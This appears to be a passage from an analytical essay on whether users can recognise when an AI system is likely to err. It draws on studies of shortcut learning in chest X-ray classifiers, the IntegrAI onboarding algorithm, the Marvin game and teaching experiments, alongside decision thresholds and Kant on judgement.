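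McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when the numbers in the formula were 7/5 and 31. The rarity of a task is easier for the user to judge than the probability of an answer, because she can see the whole problem and may guess that nobody uses the second formula.

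Training a model to reason reduced the effect of improbable answers but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that worked through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Nobody seems to have directly repeated these tests on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain how far the region still exists.

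More recently, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability problems. Average accuracy was 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and it fell by more than 20% when the researchers reworded well-known problems to disguise them. These results suggest that familiarity with a problem still affects accuracy, but the study did not test whether improbable answers cause errors.

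OpenAI hid o1's working but reported its length, which gave users one indirect clue, since o1 tended to write more when the correct answer was improbable. But treating length as a warning sign would have produced many false alarms. For example, o1 also wrote far more when forming acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, and it was still right 99.9% of the time.

A model's internal activations provide better clues. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that use these activations to predict whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. On a standard set of competition problems, a probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, was right about 84% of the time when ranking a problem the model would solve above one it would fail. A developer could use such a probe to decide which cases to mark, but a user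 who sees only the question and the answer could not apply a rule based on activations, even with a careful explanation.

### When membership depends on the answer

The best-known example of a failure region that depends on the answer comes from chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were on films without a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the classifier had apparently learned to look for the tube.

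The radiologist then labelled the test films by whether they showed a drain. The classifier ranked a film with a collapsed lung above a film without one 94% of the time when the collapsed lung had a drain, but only 77% of the time when it did not, and these untreated cases are the ones that can kill. A later paper, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), also attributes a large part of a performance gap between male and female patients to this shortcut, because the gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the test films for drains.

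Suppose a hospital warns its radiologists that "the AI misses collapsed lungs where there is no chest drain". Arguably, this warning cannot help anyone recognise that a particular film falls in the failure region.

1. A film belongs to the region only if it shows a collapsed lung and no drain.
2. The radiologist can see whether there is a drain, but nearly every film she reads has none.
3. To pick out the members among those films, she has to find out which show a collapsed lung.
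4. That is the question she wanted the AI to help with.
5. Once she has answered it herself, she no longer needs the AI's answer or a warning about it.

The radiologist who did the original work avoided this circularity because the films already had labels. He could start from known collapsed lungs and ask what the missed ones had in common. For a colleague reading a new, unlabelled film, deciding whether it belongs to the region is nearly the same task as diagnosing it unaided. If she finds only 70% of untreated collapsed lungs unaided, she can't identify more than about 70% of the region's films without also flagging healthy ones.

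The third premise can be challenged, because she does not need to be certain about a film to become suspicious of it. A partial cue could narrow the set of films, and the most obvious cue is the AI's own output. If the AI has reported a collapsed lung, it has not missed one, so she can apply the warning only to films where it answered "no".

An AI's answer can help a user identify suspect cases, but how much it helps depends on how often the AI gives that answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest films without a drain show a collapsed lung. The AI finds ten and misses ten, and it wrongly reports a collapsed lung on 49 of the other 980. It has then answered "no" on 941 films, ten of them wrongly. A "no" is a valid cue, but it reduces the number of suspect films only from 1,000 to 941.

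In a traffic-light study, Mozannar and colleagues gave participants a card with the AI's accuracy on different types of image: 86% for images with no traffic light, 62% for images with one to four, and 90% for images with more than five. The task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light, so anyone who knew that it contained one to four already had the answer.

A participant could still have used the AI's answer to judge whether it was likely to be wrong. About half of the images contained a traffic light, and the AI was right on 78% of images overall. These figures imply that it was wrong about 26% of the time when it answered "no" and about 17% when it answered "yes". This difference is a much weaker guide than the 38% error rate on the card for images with one to four lights.

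Sometimes the output carries no information at all. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five openly available models about 432 films with a collapsed lung and 432 without. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" every time, with fluent explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung and denied, without expressing doubt, that they were present. They also found none of the 432 collapsed lungs in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each one. Both models are fairly small, but a version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times larger found only 19 of the 432 in the first dataset.

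Such a complete failure is easier to warn about than a partial one. A developer can tell users to ignore the model's answers about collapsed lungs, and users can tell from the question alone when that instruction applies, without examining the film. With the older classifier, the same instruction would make users discard some useful answers, because it still had some ability to find untreated cases.

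It is also easy to overlook how bad these models' answers are. In a clinic where 2% of films show a collapsed lung, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. By error rate, its answers about collapsed lungs would not look like a failure region, even though it misses every case.

Confidence is another possible cue. Qwen2.5-VL was right about collapsed lungs half the time, but the probabilities behind its answers showed an average confidence of 97.6%. MedGemma, another of the models, was also far too confident, but about 80% of the time its internal scores still ranked a film with a collapsed lung above a film without one. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, whose estimates of its chances of resolving mathematical conjectures were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities.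 The model had chosen the problems itself and kept only those to which it gave at least an even chance. A user could therefore sometimes use confidence to decide which cases to check first, if she can see it and someone has tested it for that question.

A second AI can narrow the set further. On the films with radiologists' outlines, the model Lingshu found 86% of the collapsed lungs and wrongly reported one on 25% of the other films. If those rates held for the 1,000 films without a drain, it would flag about 262 films, including 17 of the 20 with a collapsed lung. A radiologist could then recheck 262 films instead of 1,000, but only about one in 15 of them would show a collapsed lung, and she would still miss three patients.

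The circularity argument is therefore weaker than it seems. The warning alone does not identify the films that matter, but other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms, can make some films more suspicious than others. The radiologist could also respond to the warning by searching every film without a drain more carefully for the edge of a collapsed lung. That may well be worth doing, but she would then be reading nearly all the films herself, and the AI would save her little work.

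### How IntegrAI computes a region

Someone could at least put each defining feature discussed so far into words. By contrast, IntegrAI, the onboarding algorithm Mozannar and colleagues used in their driving and exam studies, first computes a region from numbers, then uses a language model to try to describe what the cases inside have in common.

The algorithm is meant to correct how people use the AI, so it needs data on how they behave as well as on where the AI errs. For 400 images in the traffic-light study, Mozannar and colleagues collected people's own answers and their decisions to use or ignore the AI. They then trained models to estimate both for the remaining images.

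Each image first becomes a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Mozannar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that gives similar embeddings to images with similar content and to text that describes them. The AI's answer, a, goes on the end of the image's embedding, e. A region has a centre c, a list of weights w and a radius γ, and a case belongs to it if

‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ.

The algorithm subtracts the centre from the case, multiplies each difference by its weight, and checks whether the length of the result is less than the radius. The region is a ball in the weighted space.

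The weights can make membership hard to guess. For example, each case might have only two numbers, and the region might have a centre at (0, 0), weights of 1 and 0.1, and a radius of 1. A case at (0.5, 4) has weighted differences of 0.5 and 0.4 from the centre, which give a weighted distance of about 0.64, so it is inside. A case at (1.2, 0) has a weighted distance of 1.2, so it is outside, although it is much closer to the centre when the weights are ignored. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and none of them has a label such as "darkness" or "traffic".

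IntegrAI tries many starting points and adjusts the centre, weights and radius to increase the *gain*, the number of errors people would avoid by following one recommendation throughout the region, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The search penalises regions that are too small or too large, or in which too few cases call for the same recommendation. In one set of tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of the data, and the recommendation had to suit at least 80% of the cases in it. If the gain is large enough, the algorithm keeps the region and looks for another that adds to the gain.

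The next stage produces the description. Every image needs a caption, which can come from another model or from recorded details such as the weather. A language model receives the captions of 15 random images from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The algorithm then embeds this sentence and looks for the image outside the region that matches it best and the image inside that matches it worst. It adds the captions of these two counterexamples to the examples, and the language model writes a new sentence. This can repeat for several rounds.

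Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the process with a region of images of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and various weather, but not the absence of cars. The captions mentioned cars only when there were some, so the language model had no direct evidence that the region excluded them. One counterexample from outside the region was a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description had become "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

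This is a clear improvement, but a highway with three cars on it is also uncongested. A user who applied the sentence correctly would place an image of such a highway in the region, which contains only highways with no cars.

Outside examples can also stop a description from being too broad. When the region consisted of images containing an apple, the language model described it as "fruit" if it was given only examples from inside the region, and as "apple" if it was also given examples from outside. Across 73 types of object, however, the average similarity between the description and the object's name rose only from 65.1 with no outside examples to 68.0 with outside examples and ten rounds of counterexamples. Each figure had a standard error of about 3, so this difference could be due to chance.

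### Where the description and the region part company

The computed region may differ from the one that matters even before anyone tries to describe it. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and a human with known strengths and weaknesses. For example, the AI might do well in clear weather and the human badly at night. Each was right 95% of the time in its good regions, 60% in its bad ones and 75% elsewhere. The IntegrAI algorithm then had to recover these regions from the data.

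They scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. IntegrAI scored 0.02 on the driving images, 0.07 on a set of everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. Three rival methods scored at most 0.05 on the driving images, so the problem isn't limited to this algorithm. On a second measure, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, IntegrAI scored 0.24, 0.43 and 0.53 respectively, but that index doesn't correct for chance matches.

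The regions can still be useful despite these low scores. The invented regions could overlap, and a boundary is hard to detect when the AI is right 60% of the time on one side and 75% on the other. IntegrAI also searches for regions that would reduce errors, and a region can do that without matching the original boundary. But a user who learns such a region has not learned the rule that produced the errors.

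The description introduces further differences, because the language model sees a few dozen captions at most, while the region may contain thousands of images. The description cannot reliably include anything the captions leave out, such as the kind of camera or the amount of blur. The calculation that decides membership also uses the AI's answer, but the captions describe only the image. If a region consisted of night-time images on which the AI had answered "no", the description could easily mention night and omit the "no", even though the AI's answer would be the easiest feature for a user to check.

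Even a careful user can miss cases in such a region. Suppose the computed region of empty highways at night also includes a deserted toll plaza because its embedding is similar. A user who has learned the phrase "uncongested highway" looks at the toll plaza and reasonably decides it is not a highway. She misses the case even though she remembered the description, thought of it at the right moment and applied it correctly.

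In an invented example of how the losses combine, an AI has a true failure region of 100 cases, and the computed region contains 60 of them. The description fits 45 of those 60 and five of the 40 that the computed region left out, so a user who applies it perfectly identifies 50 of the 100. The example includes the extra five because a description can sometimes be better than the calculation behind it. If the AI really does fail on all empty highways at night, a person who understands that phrase will recognise some that the algorithm missed.

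An experimenter measuring recognition failure against the computed region would record 15 misses among its 60 true members, even though the user had applied the description correctly. In the studies by Mozannar and colleagues, the marks came from the computed regions, but participants had learned the regions partly through descriptions. A disagreement between a participant and a mark could therefore reflect a poor description, a poor region or a poor judgement by the participant. To separate these, researchers would need people to label cases using the description alone, with no time pressure and no AI answer to consider.

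The descriptions in the traffic-light study were very broad, and seven of the ten also listed traffic lights among the things the images contained. To check that part of the description, participants first had to answer the study's question themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that IntegrAI finds regions and describes them in separate stages. They suggest combining the two, so that the algorithm would find only regions that have an understandable description.

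## Regions without sharp edges

A description that everyone understands can still leave people unsure about particular cases. In the driving study, "uncongested highway" fits an empty road and doesn't fit a traffic jam, but careful readers could disagree about a road with a dozen cars.

Researchers use "fuzzy" for two different problems. A description of a failure region is *vague* when it leaves unclear which cases belong, as "complex questions" does. A region has *scattered errors* when the AI is often right inside it, even if it is clear which cases belong. In the hotel-review experiment, the region was clearly defined as reviews with fewer than 50 words, but the AI was still right on 40% of them.

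Developers can describe a failure region more precisely, but this doesn't change how the AI's errors are distributed. Suppose an AI's error rate falls steadily from 70% on 10-word reviews to 10% on 100-word reviews. If developers define the failure region as reviews under 50 words, users can easily tell which reviews fall in it. But a user who relies on that limit will worry about a 49-word review and accept the answer on a 51-word one, though the AI's error rate is above 40% at both lengths.

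### Disagreement about what belongs

People disagree about the edges of ordinary categories. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 college students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, for example whether an apple is a fruit, and asked the same questions again about a month later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

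Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10. In one list from the appendix, the three most typical items scored above 9, and at most 3% of the answers about whether each one belonged to the category went against the majority. Another item scored 8.04, which is still fairly typical, but 47% of the answers about it went against the majority.

Hampton reanalysed these answers in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" depended strongly on how typical the item was, though unfamiliar items caused some departures from this pattern. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives examples from related research, in which people only just counted a sink as a kitchen utensil and only just ruled out a sponge.

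The students agreed with their own earlier answers more than they agreed with each other, so each seems to have drawn a fairly steady line, but in a different place. A developer and a lawyer could likewise each apply "complex clause" consistently and still disagree about whether a particular clause is complex. Lawyers probably agree more about a technical phrase such as "exception to an exception" than students do about furniture, but few failure descriptions use words that precise.

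A *borderline case* is one on which competent people disagree, or waver, about whether the description applies. Such cases make recognition harder to measure, because calculating a hit rate requires counting every case as either inside or outside the region. Suppose an expert labels 100 cases as inside a region, and 30 of them are borderline. A user identifies all 70 clear cases and agrees with the expert on 18 of the others. Her hit rate is 88%, but her 12 misses are disagreements about what a word means. Researchers could avoid this problem by having several people label each case and reporting the clear cases separately.

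### Correct answers inside the region

Scattered errors cause a different problem, because a user's own experience can convince her that a correct warning is wrong. Suppose the lawyer has heard that her assistant misreads 60% of clauses with an exception to an exception. She is 80% confident that this warning is right. If it is wrong, she expects the assistant to misread 5% of these clauses, the same as any others. Each correct reading multiplies the odds that the warning is right by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Her confidence falls to 63% after one correct reading, 41% after two and 23% after three.

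There is a 16% chance that the assistant reads the first two correctly even though the warning is true. A lawyer in that position has reasoned well from unlucky evidence. Unnoticed errors make this worse. If people notice only half of the assistant's mistakes in the region, its error rate there looks like 30%, and the first three answers all look correct about a third of the time.

She may also keep the warning but narrow what she thinks it covers. After seeing the assistant handle several clauses with "save that" and "unless", she may decide that the warning must be about more tangled clauses. She can still recite it, but she no longer thinks of those clauses as examples.

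The best evidence on how scattered errors affect learning comes from the Marvin game, in which Bansal and colleagues varied both the rule behind the AI's errors and how regularly the errors followed it. They hired 25 workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn. Workers had to infer the rule from what they won and lost.

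Workers scored lower when the region had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also scored lower when the objects had more visible features. Different workers got different versions of each rule, so one eye-catching colour or shape can't explain the results.

By contrast, adding a feature to a one-part rule, for example making it "small red squares", raised scores. In a companion paper, Bansal and colleagues summarise the research as showing that rules with fewer features are easier to learn. Both could be true, because scores depend on more than how well workers learn the rule. A rule that names more features picks out fewer objects, so a worker who never learns it is penalised for fewer errors.

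The conditions on regularity matter more for scattered errors. The last column of the table follows from the game's payoffs, which make accepting an answer worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

| Marvin's error rate inside the region | Error rate outside | Workers choosing correctly | Compute is the better choice if the chance that the object is inside exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
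| 100% | 0% | Rose to 100% | 20% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose to 100% | 24% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose to 100% | 29% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% | 7% |

Workers could learn a region where Marvin was right 30% of the time, as long as it never erred anywhere else. Every error came from inside the region and helped reveal the rule. Once Marvin also erred outside the region, an error could mislead them about the rule. If a fifth of the objects lay in the region, about 41% of errors in the last condition would have come from outside it.

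But the payoffs may explain part of that failure. With a 15% error rate outside the region, accepting an answer there earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. A worker who was still unsure of the rule had good reason to press compute for almost every object, and little to gain from working out the rule. Errors both inside and outside the region therefore probably damage learning less than the experiment suggests.

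Bansal and colleagues also conclude that scattered errors made it harder for workers to trust Marvin. In the condition where Marvin had a 70% error rate inside the region, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of these rounds presumably involved objects inside the region, where a worker who knew the rule should have distrusted Marvin.

Real AI systems nearly always make some errors outside a failure region, so the last row is the closest to practice. But it shows what happens to people who must discover the region, whereas a warned user already knows the rule. The Marvin game didn't test whether a run of correct answers makes a warned user abandon that rule. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, reports that little research compares different patterns of AI error.

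### How far a lesson reaches

A user who has learned from examples also has to decide how similar a new case must be before the lesson applies. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, give a mathematical model of this decision. They assume that a person remembers each taught example zᵢ, together with whether to use the AI on it. For a new case z, she consults the examples in the set

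B(z) = {i : K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ},

where K measures how similar two cases seem to her and γᵢ is the similarity she requires before applying lesson i. If several lessons apply, each gets a vote in proportion to its similarity. If none does, she falls back on whatever she believed before the teaching. The paper calls γ a radius, but a higher γ demands more similarity and so covers fewer cases.

One question from their experiment shows how lessons about an AI can conflict. The question was which of two films came out first, and the passage mentioned that one of them was based on a book about golf. A participant's notes listed films among the topics on which the AI failed and books among those on which it did well.

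Suppose the question has a similarity of 0.8 to a taught example about films and 0.6 to one about books. If she requires 0.7 for the film lesson and 0.5 for the book lesson, both apply. The film lesson takes precedence because the question is more similar to its example, so she answers the question herself. If she requires 0.85 for the film lesson, only the book lesson applies, and she hands the question to the AI. She has then missed a case in the failure region because she drew the film lesson too narrowly. If she had drawn it widely enough to include every question mentioning an actor, she would have answered many questions herself that the AI would have got right.

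Scattered errors make it hard for a developer to choose how far each lesson should reach. One version of the teaching algorithm looks for a ball around each example such that the best decision is the same for every case inside it. If the developer judges each case by whether the AI got it right, the ball around an AI error has to stop before the first neighbour that the AI got right. With a 60% error rate inside the region, the chance that the ten nearest neighbours are all errors is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The developer can avoid tiny balls by allowing some mixture of best decisions within each one, but users will then see lessons fail on some of the cases they cover.

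Mozannar and colleagues simulated people who applied their lessons too narrowly or too widely. The simulated users initially relied on the AI too much. After 30 taught examples, those who applied each lesson to the right range of cases had accuracy 6.4 percentage points below that of a perfect decision-maker. With random errors in that range, the gap was 9.7 points, and without teaching it was 16.7. Teaching therefore kept most of its benefit in the simulation even when users misjudged where a lesson applied. The simulation assumes that people follow the model, and the researchers couldn't observe how widely real participants applied their lessons.

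### Half the participants found the region

Their experiment with real people used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer and politics, and always wrong on others, such as plants and films. It made no scattered errors, so any doubt about whether a question fell in a failure region came from the edges of the topics.

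Fifty people practised on nine questions, each from a different topic. After each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, followed by two similar questions and ten words typical of the surrounding cases. Then they wrote down a lesson. In the test, they either answered each of 15 new questions themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer. The AI was wrong on eight of the 15. Each participant's lessons stayed on the screen throughout.

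Only half of the participants wrote accurate lessons, for example that the AI was bad at questions about plants. Some of the others described the failure region too narrowly or too broadly. One limited the plant lesson to "multi-faceted questions about continental species", and another generalised from musicians to people.

Participants with accurate lessons scored 62.8 on the test and the others scored 53.5, on a scale where 100 means that every answer exactly matched the correct words. Mozannar and colleagues classified the lessons without looking at the scores, but they could randomly assign only who received the teaching, not who understood it. Good readers may write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. Participants with accurate lessons took less time per question, about 32 seconds compared with about 41, which fits a difference in ability better than a difference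 in effort.

The taught participants scored 58.2 overall, almost the same as the 57.6 of an untaught group, but the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group learned from examples without the similar questions or the lists of words, and only 14 of its 50 members wrote accurate lessons. This comparison was randomised, so it better supports the idea that showing people the surroundings of an example helps them draw the right lesson. The two methods also chose different examples, which may account for some of the difference.

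Even an accurate lesson on the screen didn't reliably stop participants from handing the AI questions in its bad topics. They handed over about eight of the 15 questions, and the AI answered only 53.4% of them correctly. Since the AI was wrong on every question in its bad topics, about 3.7 of the questions they handed over must have come from there. Participants therefore kept only 4.3 of the eight questions the AI would get wrong, and 2.7 of the seven it would get right. If keeping a question meant identifying it as inside the region, their hit rate would be 53% and their false alarm rate 39%.

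Mozannar and colleagues conclude that people may misapply a rule even when they can see it. Another explanation is that participants relied on the AI because they had no answer of their own. The researchers had removed a relevant sentence from each passage, which made some questions difficult or impossible to answer. A participant who was stuck lost nothing by handing the question to the AI, even if she knew it was bad at the topic. Asking participants to sort the questions by topic would have shown how many they put in the wrong one.

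### The user's own sense of difficulty

A user who can't tell whether a description applies to her question may go by how hard she finds it. If she knows only that an AI struggles with "complex questions", a question she finds hard will seem to qualify. This works reasonably well for judging other people, who tend to find the same things hard, but it can mislead her about an AI. For example, GPT-4 did far worse at decoding the shift cipher when the sentence was strange, although a person decoding it by hand does the same work for a strange sentence as for an ordinary one.

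Some research suggests that people do judge AI this way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought an AI was less accurate overall if its errors were on easy tasks than if they were on hard ones. That makes sense if they assume that an AI finds the same tasks hard as people do, because they would then expect an AI that fails an easy task to fail harder ones too. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan as evidence that people often can't predict an AI's performance on one task from seeing its performance on another.

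Other results count against the idea. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. One third received no feedback. When these participants thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimates for other people but barely changed their estimates for the AI. On average, they expected the AI to beat them by three questions out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8.

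The results are less clear for participants who received feedback. Kelly and colleagues compared statistical models of how people form these estimates. One model assumed that participants expected the AI to find the same sets hard as they did, though its overall ability could differ. Another assumed no connection between which sets participants found hard and which they expected the AI to find hard. These two models predicted participants' ratings of the AI almost equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −2.18 and −2.13 (higher is better). The study also measured difficulty over whole sets, so it gives little evidence about whether finding a single question hard makes someone doubt the AI's answer to it.

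Kelly and colleagues also found that participants expected an AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's, and that feedback did not fully correct this expectation. When the edge of a failure region is vague, a user with this expectation may judge a doubtful case by her general impression of the AI. If that impression is good, she will tend to treat the case as outside the region.

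In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But bids did not differ significantly by which diagrams the tool got wrong, averaging 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones.

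Two other results fit the prediction better. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be fell more after errors on simple diagrams. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

An average bid could also hide what participants had learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid low for those and high for complex ones, and end up with the same average as someone who had noticed the reverse. Anyone could also see how many boxes a diagram had, so the pattern was easy to notice, and people may not have needed to rely on their own sense of difficulty, as they would with a vague description. Anthis and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with errors tied to less noticeable features, which would be a better test.

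The evidence is therefore mixed on how often people use their own difficulty as a stand-in, but the habit would do harm where it exists. Suppose an AI errs on 60% of the cases in a region, and a user errs on 5% of those that feel easy to her and 50% of those that feel hard. She would prevent 55 errors by deciding 100 easy-feeling cases herself, but only ten by deciding 100 hard-feeling ones. If she steps in only when a case feels hard, she takes over the cases where she can help least. The lawyer may have accepted the answer about the roof partly because the clause looked simple to her, but that simplicity also meant she could have corrected the answer.

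### When to treat a doubtful case as inside

A user doesn't have to settle whether a case belongs to the region before deciding what to do with it. Let q be the probability that it belongs. As before, a₁ and a₀ are the AI's error rates inside and outside the region, and u is the user's own. The AI's chance of error on this case is

qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀,

and she should decide the case herself when this is greater than u. Rearranging gives

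q > (u − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀).

If the assistant is wrong in 60% of cases inside the region and 5% outside it, and the lawyer is wrong in 20%, the threshold is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. She should therefore read a clause herself if the chance that it is an exception to an exception is above 27%, even if it probably isn't one. At a 40% chance, the assistant will be wrong 27% of the time and she will be wrong 20% of the time. The threshold already accounts for the extra errors she makes on false alarms.

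The threshold depends heavily on how scattered the errors are and how good the user is. In the table, the AI's error rate outside the region is always 5%.

| User's own error rate | AI errs on 60% inside | AI errs on 40% inside | AI errs on 30% inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% | 71% | No benefit |

A skilled user should treat even cases that are unlikely to be in the failure region as if they were. A less skilled user should take over only the cases most clearly inside it, or none, if many of the AI's answers there are correct. Two people who understand the same warning equally well may therefore need to act on it differently.

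Deciding a case also takes the user time. If losing that time is a fraction k as bad as an error, the threshold becomes (u + k − a₀)/(a₁ − a₀). With k at 5%, it rises from 27% to 36%. Higher stakes make k smaller, which lowers the threshold towards 27%, but it can't fall below that because the user also makes errors.

The meaning of q is less obvious when the description is vague. There is a definite answer to whether an X-ray came from the older scanner, even if the radiologist doesn't know it, but there may be none to whether a clause is "complex". One substitute for q is the share of competent people who would apply the description, provided that the AI's error rate rises linearly with that share. If three lawyers in ten would call a clause complex, the assistant would then misread it 21.5% of the time, and a lawyer who errs on 20% would do slightly better to read it herself.

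Developers could test that assumption by asking several people to label the same cases and measuring the AI's error rate on the cases where they disagree. If the AI is wrong on more than 20% of those cases, a user who is wrong on 20% of them would do better to decide them herself, even without an agreed definition of "complex".

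## Matching a general description to a particular case

The phrase "an exception to an exception" is fairly precise, and the lawyer can see every word that makes the roof clause one. She still has to connect the phrase to the clause, and she can fail to do so even while remembering the warning.

### Kant's regress

In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguishes understanding, which gives a person rules, from judgement, which lets her tell whether a case falls under one. He argues that rules can never replace judgement (A133/B172).

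1. To use a rule, a person has to decide whether the case in front of her falls under it.
2. General instructions for making that decision would be another rule.
3. To use this second rule, she would again have to decide whether the case falls under it, and instructions for that would be a third rule.
4. At some point, therefore, she has to apply a rule without a further rule to guide her.

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a second rule, that terms such as "except", "unless" and "save that" introduce exceptions. The lawyer then has to decide whether "provided that" is such a term. It sometimes introduces an exception and sometimes an ordinary condition. The developer could write a third rule for telling these apart, but that rule would have doubtful cases too.

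The argument shows that the user must still judge whether a case fits a failure description, however long the description is. It doesn't show that this judgment is hard. A chain of rules can end in a step that almost nobody gets wrong, such as counting words to apply the rule "fewer than 50 words".

Kant also draws a stronger conclusion, that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. The regress doesn't support this, because it only rules out teaching judgement by rules alone. A teacher can also use examples and correct a student's mistakes. Kant partly concedes this when he writes that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still stumble in applying them. He attributes this either to a lack of natural talent or to too little training through examples and practice.

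He thought that examples sharpen judgement but seldom fit the rule exactly, and that people who rely on them may stop trying to understand the rule in general. Experiments can test how far training helps people match a description to a case.

### Twenty people learn where GPT-3.5 fails

Stringham and colleagues ran such an experiment with the exam questions on which Mozannar and colleagues had found that onboarding did not improve accuracy. They first checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo had failure regions worth teaching. The *coverage* of a group of questions is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. Its *error ratio* is the number of questions in the group that the model gets wrong divided by the number it gets right. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of its questions wrong.

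All five maths subjects passed this test, as did two health subjects, which together contained 36.7% of the model's errors in health. A lack of regions to teach therefore doesn't explain the earlier result.

They then showed 20 people 20 questions each. Participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and gave their reasons, but did not answer the questions themselves. Next they learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and practised with feedback. Finally they judged the same 20 questions again, in a random order and without feedback. IntegrAI had generated the descriptions, which are themselves a source of noise.

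Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better after the teaching. The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without a graduate background in computer science and 11 points for people with one. The effect was large by convention, with a Cohen's d (the average gain divided by a measure of how much people varied) of 0.88. Still, one participant's accuracy after the teaching was 25%.

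The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Named in a description | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | Yes | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | Yes | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | Yes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Public relations | Yes | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Business ethics | No | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| High-school computer science | No | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Anatomy | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
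| High-school statistics | No | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | No | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | No | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Predictions improved on nine subjects, and the descriptions named eight of them. They named none of the four subjects on which predictions got worse.

The moral scenarios are questions about whether someone's behaviour is wrong. Before the teaching, participants correctly expected the model to fail in 16 of about 25 judgements, and afterwards in only three of about 25 (the totals are inferred from the percentages). Stringham and colleagues think that participants matched these questions to a description of sociology, a subject on which the model tends to succeed. The counts also fit a broader explanation, in which participants could have concluded from the whole set of descriptions that the model is bad at questions about numbers and good at questions about people.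 They would then have expected it to do well on moral questions without thinking of sociology.

In either case, participants applied a description of one of the model's strengths to cases outside it. Nobody had told them that the model fails on moral scenarios, so they were not overlooking a known failure region. They still failed to match the description to the right cases, and this was dangerous because it made them expect success where they had previously been suspicious.

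The drops in statistics and machine learning are harder to interpret. Stringham and colleagues suggest that participants applied a description of weakness in maths and "quantitative calculations" to these subjects. After the teaching, participants expected the model to succeed less often and their predictions became less accurate, so the model must usually have answered the questions they saw correctly. But its accuracy on machine learning as a whole was only 43%, according to the card in the earlier study, and statistics was one of the five maths subjects that had passed the test for a failure region. Participants who expected failure may have judged the subject correctly but seen questions that the model happened to get right. When an AI's errors are scattered, scoring people by whether it answered correctly can make a good judgement that a case falls in a failure region look like a mistake.

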